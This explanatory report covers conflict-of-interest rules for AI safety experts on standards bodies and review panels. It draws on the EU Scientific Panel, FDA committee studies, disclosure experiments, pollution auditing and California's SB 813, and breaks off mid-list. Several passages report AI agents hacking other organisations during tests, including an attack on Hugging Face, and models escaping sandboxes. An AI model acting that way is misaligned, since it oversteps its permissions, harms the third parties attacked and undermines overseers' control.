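# Conflict-of-interest rules for independent AI safety researchers who serve on standards bodies

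## Who sits on these bodies and what counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict-of-interest rule limits what people may do in a public role when they have a private stake in the result. Organisations that set AI safety standards, or judge companies against them, need such rules because few people understand the most advanced AI systems well, and many of those who do have worked for, taken research money from or tested models for the companies that build them. Some bodies exclude these experts, some admit them but keep them out of certain decisions, and others ask only that they declare their ties.

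A recent case involves the European Union's Scientific Panel, 60 experts who advise on the enforcement of the EU's AI Act. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In one incident, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) by the Portuguese news site ECO. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Since then, it has contributed questions to the Commission's AI Office for its requests for information to the two companies, according to the Commission's *AI Act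 scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

If a member of the panel had a consulting contract with one of the two, that member would be helping to question a client whose answers could lead to a large fine. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The EU rule forbids members to hold contracts that could affect their independence in this way.

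### Writing standards, assessing companies, advising the enforcer

How strict a rule should be depends partly on the work the experts do, and discussions of AI oversight often run three jobs together.

Standards bodies write general standards, which set criteria for a whole class of AI systems, such as how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. In the EU, the best known are harmonised standards, which a European standardisation organisation adopts at the Commission's request. A participant with a tie to a company can do harm, for example by pressing for a test that the company's models already pass. But the standard applies to everyone in the industry, and other participants can object before it is final.

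Assessing a company against a standard is closer to auditing. The AI Act calls this conformity assessment for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 3* defines the outside bodies that do it through testing, certification and inspection. In California, SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, AI auditors designated by the state as qualified to assess AI risks. An auditor's verdict helps or harms one company, so a tie to that company matters much more than it would on a drafting committee.

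The Scientific Panel is a review panel, meaning a group of experts that assesses particular companies or models, or advises the authority that does. It advises the authority that enforces the law and does not write standards. Its members do not issue certificates or impose fines, but they can influence which companies the authority investigates and what it asks them.

The boundary is a little blurred in practice. The panel's tasks under *Article 68*, the article that created it (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), include contributing to tools and methods for evaluating general-purpose AI models, such as benchmarks. (General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks.) If the AI Office adopted a benchmark on the panel's advice, companies might well treat it as a standard. A member who owned the rights to a rival benchmark would then have a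 stake in the outcome, even if nobody was investigating a company.

### The Scientific Panel's members and powers

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve 24-month terms, which the Commission can renew. They sit in a personal capacity, so they represent no employer and cannot send a colleague in their place. According to the Commission, most work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

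The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to come from the EU or from associated countries such as Norway and Iceland, and gives each of those countries one to three seats if it has suitable candidates. The Commission pays a fee only to members who lead or assist on a task that the AI Office has requested. Most members therefore earn their main income elsewhere, and any inquiry into conflicts has to begin with that income.

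The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it and decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require the company to act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as one with systemic risk. That classification brings further duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

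The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The rapporteur, the member who leads a given task, makes the request and needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office may refuse. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate models on its behalf. The Commission makes the decisions, but a member's view can significantly influence them.

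The panel's work so far has been largely preparatory, apart from the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and began to scope its work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission mentions no qualified alert in its report of that meeting.

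### Interests and conflicts

A person has a conflict of interest when an interest of theirs may compromise, or may reasonably be seen to compromise, their independent judgement in a role. The European Commission used almost the same definition in its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

A conflict of interest can be financial or non-financial. The examples in *Conflicts of interests*, from the British public research funder UK Research and Innovation, include shares, consulting fees, a close friend's shares, a gain in professional reputation, and membership of a pressure group. On that view, a member of a standards body who campaigns against an AI company and one who advises it both have an interest to declare.

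UKRI's definition covers judgement that is impaired, could be impaired, or is seen by others as impaired. These correspond to actual, potential and apparent conflicts (UKRI calls the last kind "perceived"). Suppose a university researcher joins a review panel while working as a paid adviser to an AI company. If the panel assigns her to examine that company, she has an actual conflict, because she owes loyalty to the company and impartiality to the panel. If the panel is reviewing other companies, her conflict is only potential, but it would become actual if the panel assigned her to examine the company she advises. If she had instead stopped advising the company two years ago and kept no shares in it, she might have only an apparent conflict, because an outsider who learned of the old contract could doubt her judgement even if it was unimpaired.

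The Commission counts a perceived conflict of interest only if the perception is reasonable, while UKRI's definition has no such limit. The limit is worth having because without it, anyone could get a critic removed from a panel just by voicing a suspicion.

An interest becomes a conflict only when there is a task it could affect, so the same consulting contract may disqualify someone from one task and be irrelevant to another. The European Commission told applicants in its guidance that a "yes" on the declaration form does not automatically disqualify anyone, and that officials decide whether the interest conflicts with the subject at hand. The form covers too much for automatic disqualification to be practical. One question is whether the applicant has, in the past five years, held any position, paid or unpaid, that involved defending an opinion in the panel's field, and few people who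 work on AI policy could honestly answer no.

### Four reasons for exclusion

Bodies that exclude people with commercial ties do so for four reasons, and none of them depends on anyone acting in bad faith.

The most familiar problem is biased judgement. A researcher might spend a year testing one company's models under contract, working with engineers who answer her questions promptly and fix the faults she finds. Later, on a panel, she reads the company's account of an incident, which is vague at the crucial point. She assumes the best because she remembers those engineers, whereas a stranger would have asked for the logs. She hasn't lied and wants nothing from the company. Most research on how often this happens, and how large the effect is, comes from other fields.

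People also find it hard to review their own work. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluation among their subjects. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models. Suppose one of those experts sits on the panel. Before a model's release, he judged that its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs during tests, was secure, but the model later got out. He would now be helping to decide whether his own tests had been good enough. He may sincerely believe they were, since he chose his methods because he thought they would be.

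Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that do such testing, can also come under scrutiny. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen listed some of them, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as sources of recent loss-of-control incidents.

A member can have a conflict of interest even when no company is paying them. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, when the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether the appointment could affect that member's impartiality in a task already under way. If so, another member takes over the task already under way. Time does little to reduce the conflict, because the evaluation remains the evaluator's own work long after the contract ends.

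Confidential information raises a separate difficulty, even for people who are trying to keep their promises. When the panel obtains a company's documents through the AI Office, only the rapporteur and the contributors on that task may see them, and the rapporteur must first declare that he or she will use them only for the stated purpose. Suppose a contributor who also advises a competitor reads how the company's containment system failed. When the competitor asks her opinion of a similar design, she reveals nothing but steers her client away from it, because she cannot forget what she has read. Conversely, a member who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with a client may be unable to tell the panel about an incident it ought to know about.

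Finally, a body can lose public trust even when its judgement is sound. Suppose a member's husband takes a job in the accounts department of an AI company. The panel, on good evidence, decides against issuing an alert about that company's newest model, and a journalist then reports the marriage. Much of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was correct or a favour. This is partly why the Commission publishes members' declarations of interests. In its call for experts, it described public scrutiny of these declarations as necessary for public confidence.

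Such doubts can also help a company under investigation. Commission officials say the AI Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, and Punto Informatico expects that broad reading to lead to legal disputes. A company in such a dispute could object that a panel member had ties to one of its rivals. The Commission would then have to defend its choice of experts as well as the substance of its case.

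### How far exclusion reaches

An exclusion rule must specify which companies it covers, and two terms in the AI Act are easy to confuse. A provider is, broadly, anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. "Operator" is a much broader term that, under Article 3, covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as an overarching category for all the main actors.

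Deployers broaden the term "operator" the most. A deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that reads scans with AI software is therefore an operator, and so is a university that runs a chatbot for its students. Read literally, a rule against employees of "any operator" would exclude a large share of academic researchers. Article 68 requires independence from providers only. For a particular case, the narrower term "reviewed operator" is often more useful. It means the company whose AI system or conduct a body is currently assessing.

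Many standards committees seat company employees rather than exclude them. The Commission uses more than one model. On the day it announced the Scientific Panel, it also announced an Advisory Forum, whose work includes advising on standardisation. The forum's members come from industry, academia and civil society, and standardisation bodies have a permanent role in it.

Some people doubted that strict exclusion suited even the Scientific Panel. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote before the appointments that the best AI experts often have industry links through research grants, policy work or red-teaming contracts, in which a company hires outsiders to attack its models to find weaknesses. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, saw no necessary problem in this as long as a decent number of members had no such links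 and the panel was impartial as a group. His argument best answers the worry about bias, since colleagues can challenge or outvote a member who favours a client. It is weaker on confidential information, because a member who has read a competitor's documents knows what is in them however balanced the rest of the panel is.

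## What research shows about financial ties and expert judgement

People who worry about bias assume that a financial tie changes what an expert concludes. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, where committees of outside experts vote on new drugs and report their financial interests. The strongest field experiment was in pollution auditing. Research on AI has mainly measured who funds whom, rather than whether funding changes experts' conclusions.

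### Votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults advisory committees on questions such as whether to approve a new drug. Like the EU's Scientific Panel, these committees advise an authority that makes the decision itself. The company seeking approval is called the sponsor.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model with several variables to compare members who had financial ties to the sponsor with members who had no ties to any affected company. She reported odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means members with ties were more likely to side with the sponsor.

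The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members whose only ties were to the sponsor as for members without ties (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100). If a member without ties had an even chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with such a tie would have a chance of about 60 per cent. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high as for members without ties (p = 0.005). The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* puts their chance of voting for the sponsor at 84 per cent. But for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds were only 1.16 times as high (p = 0.48), a difference that chance could easily explain.

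The study does not establish that ties to several companies cancel out. They might, because someone with many clients depends less on each of them, and a decision that helps one may hurt another. If so, a researcher who has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be a safer panel member than one who has worked only for OpenAI. But the p-values imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1.0 to 2.1 for members tied only to the sponsor and 0.8 to 1.8 for members also tied to competitors. These overlap too much to establish a difference between the two groups. The interval for advisory boards runs from about 1.6 to 15, so that association could be modest or very large.

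In comments published by Relias Media, Pham-Kanter concluded from the pattern that "not all ties are alike" and warned that screening experts simply by counting their ties would exclude some good ones along with the bad.

### Why a biased vote may not come from the tie

None of these figures proves that the money changed anyone's vote. Companies often hire doctors as advisers who already think well of their drugs, and those doctors might have voted for approval without a fee. The same could happen in AI if a company gave its testing contracts to researchers who already thought its safety work was good.

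Expertise also complicates comparisons between experts with and without financial ties. A specialist in a rare disease is more likely than a general physician to have advised the few companies that work on it. She may also vote differently because she knows how few other treatments her patients have. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises this problem and uses a model of voting on FDA advisory committees to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias associated with ties.

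Screening probably pushes the results the other way. Federal rules bar committee members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, and the FDA checks for conflicts using a form that members fill out, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). If screening worked even moderately well in the years that Pham-Kanter studied, the members with the largest stakes never voted. Her data would then cover the milder ties that got through and be of little use for predicting what a major shareholder might do.

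*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reached a different result for the same committees. It found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, explained their votes better than their finances did.

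The same study found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of the committees fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Perhaps the less expert members found fewer faults in the sponsors' evidence. But the rise could have had other causes, such as better drugs coming up for review, and more approvals are not necessarily worse decisions. The result is still a concern for exclusion rules in AI, where the supply of experts is also small. A rule that removes a modest bias could do harm if it also removes the people most able to spot a misleading safety report.

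### What the pooled studies add

A single study of one agency may mislead, so researchers have also combined the results of many studies. In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of drugs and medical devices. They compared how often documents favoured a product when written by authors or committee members with and without financial conflicts. They expressed the difference as a relative risk, where 1.20 means that favourable results were 20 per cent more common when there was a conflict.

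| What the studies compared | Studies pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Individual committee members' votes | 3 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |
| Opinion pieces | 4 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews of research | 4 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types of document together | 13 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

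The intervals for all four types of document include 1, so none of them alone rules out there being no association. The figure for individual votes is the smallest and, because it draws on 17,816 votes, the most precise. The interval for the combined figure also excludes 1, but the researchers decided to calculate that figure only after they had planned the rest of the review.

For AI, the votes most closely match the work of a review panel, while clinical guidelines are closer to standards, since both tell a whole profession what to do. The guideline estimate is based on just 86 documents, and it leaves open whether a company's consultant on a standards committee would do no harm or a lot.

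Nejstgaard and colleagues judged 20 of the 21 studies inadequate on at least one of their quality criteria. Fifteen did not deal properly with confounding, so something other than the conflict of interest could explain the difference. Some, for example, compared documents about different cancer drugs for different conditions. Eleven studies relied entirely on the interests that authors had disclosed in the documents themselves. If some authors hid their ties, those studies counted them as independent, which would make the gap between the groups look smaller than it was. The review is also not a fully independent check on Pham-Kanter, because it lists her among the researchers whose studies it included.

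The review also has gaps that matter for AI. It excluded institutional conflicts, such as a professor's employment at a university that works with industry. It found only one study of non-financial interests, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) was wide enough to include no difference. The radiologists' interest was also partly financial, since they often earn money from screening. A rule that treats a campaigner against AI companies like a consultant to one may be sensible, but this research offers little support for it.

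Zenner's argument that enough unconflicted members can keep a panel impartial also has little support. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between documents where most authors or members had conflicts and those where only a minority did. But they had too little data to rule out a difference, and no study let them compare a conflicted chair with a conflicted ordinary member.

The latest review of FDA committees, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026), examined 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed, since some studies found no significant association with financial conflicts. The pattern was much stronger among members of the public who testify at the meetings, where speakers with financial conflicts had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Selection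 could explain much of this, because companies have reason to support people who already praise their products.

A rule that covers only expert members leaves a gap, because other participants can also sway a committee. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined the lay representatives on FDA committees. Some of them are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund, and the FDA has paid less attention to those ties than to scientists' own ties.

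### Experiments on disclosure

Many bodies let members take part once they have declared their interests. This works only if the people who hear the declaration adjust for it correctly and the declaration does not change the member's advice. Laboratory experiments have found evidence against both assumptions.

A typical experiment pairs an adviser with someone who has to estimate something like the value of a jar of coins or the price of a house. The adviser has better information but earns more if the estimate is too high. The experimenters tell only some of the estimators about this incentive. Because the experimenters decide who is told, a difference between the groups reflects the effect of disclosure. They also don't select advisers for their existing views, as a drug company might.

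Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. Advisers who have declared an interest may feel morally free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning, or they may exaggerate on purpose to offset the discount they expect.

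Suppose an adviser believes a jar holds 20 dollars. If she doesn't disclose her incentive, she says 24, and the estimator believes her. If she does disclose it, she says 30, and the estimator subtracts 3 dollars and settles on 27. His estimate is further from the truth even though he has more information.

In later experiments, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested these explanations. Their paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined moral licence and deliberate exaggeration as separate ways disclosure can lead to worse advice. In a task that involved estimating house prices, advisers again gave more inflated figures when the estimators knew about their conflicts. The researchers still thought transparency desirable, provided that nobody treated it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

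One problem with disclosure is that it does not tell listeners how much to discount what they hear. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Moore pointed out that a patient may suspect that an outside relationship influences a doctor but cannot tell how much. Members of an AI panel would face the same problem if a colleague disclosed a consulting contract and then argued that the client's containment system was sound.

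Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harmful effects in some studies. But they argue that experiments with positive results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In real committees, bias is usually harder to see. Cain co-wrote the original studies, so he has a professional stake in the dispute, though that does not make his objection wrong.

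Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, even though reputation might be expected to keep advisers honest. They also suggested that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That suggestion applies poorly to a review panel, because its members do not compete for the authority's business from one meeting to the next.

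How far the laboratory results apply to AI depends on who receives the advice. Members of the Scientific Panel are experts who serve together for two years and can ask to see the evidence behind a colleague's claim, so they are better placed to judge it than someone estimating the coins in a jar. A member of the public reading a published declaration is much closer to the estimator's position. Disclosure may also work in a way these experiments don't capture, by persuading experts to turn down contracts they would rather not declare.

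### The Gujarat auditing experiment

The most informative field evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. The gap suggests that auditors often skipped some of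 the measurements despite these safeguards.

The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them in a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant had to use that auditor, so it could no longer shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
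3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the checks but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

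Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could count false reports in both groups. Under the old system, about 56 per cent of the colleges' readings met the legal limits, but the compliance rate auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

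The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The standard error was 3.9 points, so the true reduction was probably between 16 and 31 points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports showed compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system, so better auditors cannot explain the change. In Gujarat, at least, much of the bias disappeared when the incentives changed, although earlier writers on accounting had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

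The plants responded too, cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The drop came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes was responsible for the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. If pay rose without any checks, auditors could keep the extra money and continue inventing figures.

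The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives a partial clue to its effect. Reported pollution in the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system (standard error 0.09). But the bonus started everywhere in the new system at the same time, so something else that happened then could account for the rise. The Gujarat experiment does not prove that paying AI evaluators from a common fund would make them honest. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors and checkers might learn to collude over time.

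For AI, the closest parallel is a third-party evaluator that a developer chooses and pays. The experiment is much less relevant to an academic on a standards committee who once held a research grant, since nobody is paying her for a particular verdict. Checking an evaluator's work is also harder in AI. A second team can measure the same chimney, and it can rerun a benchmark if it has the same model and settings, but it can't take a similar measurement to settle whether a company's account of a sandbox escape is adequate.

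Duflo and colleagues point to a similar pattern in credit ratings, which do involve a good deal of judgement. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Comparing ratings of the same companies removes one of the main weaknesses of the medical studies, although this was not an experiment.

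### What researchers have measured in AI

Around the start of this decade, Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* compared technology companies' influence on academics with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of research. More recent work has measured the technology companies' funding, but not its effect on academics' judgement.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that, at leading AI conferences, papers with Big Tech funding had greater citation impact, were more insular and relied more heavily on recent work. Public and non-profit institutions remained the main funders of AI research, although industry's share was rising in some fields. Company funding may help a paper get noticed, or companies may simply fund researchers whose work would have been noticed anyway. We cannot infer from either explanation whether these researchers would judge their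 funder leniently in a safety review.

Affiliation is an even rougher measure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counted a natural language processing paper as an industry paper if at least one author worked in industry. A paper by ten academics and one company engineer therefore counts the same as one written entirely inside the company.

Poor disclosure makes it difficult to measure the influence of financial ties more accurately. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that disclosure norms appear to vary between journals and suggests that some journals may need to audit past papers for undisclosed interests. It also notes that academics benefit from working with companies, including by getting data they could not otherwise get.

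*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) alleges that an article on AI policy did not disclose the commercial affiliations of 5 of its 17 authors. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. Future regulation might affect all of these companies. One disputed article does not show how common such omissions are. But if they are widespread, a standards body cannot rely on a candidate's publications to reveal her commercial ties, and a study that did so would count some conflicted experts as independent.

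None of these studies measures bias on AI standards bodies or review panels. The Scientific Panel's votes on qualified alerts could eventually provide some evidence, if the Commission recorded how each member voted and let researchers see the results. But even if all 60 members voted on ten alerts, researchers would have only 600 votes, and Pham-Kanter could draw only uncertain conclusions from 15,739. It would be quicker to run an experiment in which researchers give AI experts the same incident report, change the company's name at random, and see whether those with ties to the named company judge it more kindly.

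## Choosing between exclusion, balanced membership and disclosure

A standards body must first decide whether people with ties to companies may join at all, and then which ties are too close. Exclusion keeps these people out. Balanced membership gives companies seats but limits how many any one group can hold. Disclosure admits everyone and publishes their interests. Many bodies combine these models, and the right combination depends on what the body does.

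### Exclusion

Under exclusion, officials check candidates' ties before appointing them and reject anyone whose ties break the rule. The EU's Scientific Panel works this way, since the AI Act requires its experts to be independent of providers. Because the check comes early, the panel should have fewer arguments about who may take part when a new company comes under scrutiny.

Exclusion suits bodies that judge particular companies or advise on cases against them, where a tie to one company matters most and outsiders can rarely check the result.

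The main danger of a strict exclusion rule is that the panel may not know enough to check what companies tell it. Suppose a company says it cannot tell from its logs which of its AI agents sent a particular command. An engineer who had recently built such a logging system would know whether to believe this, but the rule would have kept her off the panel. The panel would have to take the company's word or ask someone else with industry ties.

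A panel that excludes experts can still hear them as witnesses, who answer questions and leave before the members deliberate. Witnesses can be partial too, as public testimony at FDA meetings suggests, so the panel should ask them about their ties.

### Balanced membership

A standards body with balanced membership allows people with interests in the outcome to serve, but tries to prevent any one interest from outvoting the others. This approach suits general standards because companies know what is technically feasible and will have to apply the result.

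The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the organisations that write American National Standards, sorts committee members into interest categories such as producers, users and general interest. It usually considers a committee balanced if no category holds more than a third of the seats, for safety standards, or a majority, for other standards.

On a 21-member committee writing an AI safety standard, developers' employees could therefore hold at most seven seats. Whether those seven could block a draft that the other 14 members support depends on the approval threshold. They could not if approval takes two-thirds of the votes. They could under the 75 per cent threshold used by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, because 14 of 21 votes is only 67 per cent.

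The categories can also obscure financial ties to AI developers. A consultancy that earns most of its income from developers might sit in the general-interest category, and a bank that uses a developer's models might count as a user even if it also owns shares in the developer.

Committees also differ in whom a member represents. In some IEEE projects, each participant votes as an individual and must state their affiliation, while in others each company or organisation has one vote. The main international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has countries as its members. Each takes part through its national standards body, which nominates experts to the working groups that write the drafts. In these groups, the experts speak for themselves and work by consensus. Each country then has one vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are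 in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

One vote per country prevents a large country from dominating, but not a large company. A multinational can have employees in several national delegations, which may then take similar positions.

The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, matters more for the AI Act because it drafts the harmonised standards. It also works through national delegations, although larger countries have more weight in the final vote. A 2022 EU regulation reserves the main decisions on harmonised standards for delegates of the national bodies, so companies cannot vote on them directly, but their employees can still sit on the national committees that instruct those delegates. European consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the drafting but have no vote on the final text.

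Critics say that companies dominate JTC 21 anyway. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group in Brussels, reported in early 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Those members had the opportunity to influence the text, but the headcount does not show that they weakened it. Outsiders would find that hard to establish because much of the drafting happens in private.

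Defenders reply that standards need the people who build the systems. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce argued in a dispute over the state's AI auditing law that a small state commission could never match established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, added that SC 42 had already published more than 20 AI standards. Both groups represent companies with a stake in who writes the standards, but their point about expertise holds for any committee that must cover subjects as different as hospital software and cyberattacks.

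Balanced membership may not produce balanced attendance if the academics are unpaid. A company engineer attends meetings on salary and has colleagues to read the drafts. An academic gives up research time, usually earns no credit towards promotion, and may have to find money for travel and, in some countries, for the national body's membership fee. Suppose a working group has five company engineers and five academics. If the engineers attend every meeting and the academics attend one in three, a typical meeting has five engineers and one or two academics, and the engineers write most of the text. EU-funded grants for standards experts help, and a body that relies on balanced membership should treat such grants as part of its conflict-of-interest policy.

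Balanced membership also fails when the groups that should check each other want the same thing. Two rival developers will each resist a benchmark that favours the other, but both may prefer audits that are quick and cheap.

### Disclosure

Disclosure leaves others to account for a person's interests. It suits bodies that collect information for a separate decision-maker, who can compare what different people say and check it. For example, a footnote in the Business Software Alliance's letter against California's law lists OpenAI and Microsoft among the group's members, so a legislator can see whose interests the group represents and check its claims against the bill.

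Disclosure is weaker when the listener cannot check the advice. In 2026, Illinois' legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that would require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors every year. According to the Assembly Committee's summary, each audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any conflicts among the people who did the audit. A reader who learns of such a conflict must still decide how much to discount the report, and people in the laboratory experiments usually discounted biased advice too little.

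### How California's SB 813 changed

California's legislators tried several of these designs in a single bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions. The first was about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, and legislators then replaced that text with a plan for AI.

Under the first AI version of the bill, California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models as safe, and a developer sued for harm could have used the certificate as a defence. Under the next version, the certificate created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. That version also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for the certifiers. Such rules would have been necessary because a lenient certifier is worth a lot of money to a developer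 when its certificates help to defeat lawsuits.

By January 2026 the plan relied on a public body instead. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a California AI Standards and Safety Commission set up by the state's Government Operations Agency. The commission would have designated the independent verification organizations. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the commission would consist of AI industry experts, academics and public officials, and would write voluntary standards.

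That combined writing standards with choosing auditors, and the two jobs call for different rules. Industry members who help write a general standard are doing ordinary standards work. If they also help choose the auditors, they may be choosing who will examine their own employers.

The draft of 16 June 2026 separated the jobs to some extent. It moved the commission to another state department, the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which would designate the IVOs while the commission wrote the standards and the criteria for designation. The draft also spelled out seven seats:

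- one for a company that develops or deploys AI and has more than 100 workers
- one for a similar company with fewer than 100 workers
- one for an academic with experience of researching AI safety
- one for civil society
- one for someone representing workers' interests
- one for the president of the state's accountancy board, or a substitute
- one for the attorney general, or a substitute.

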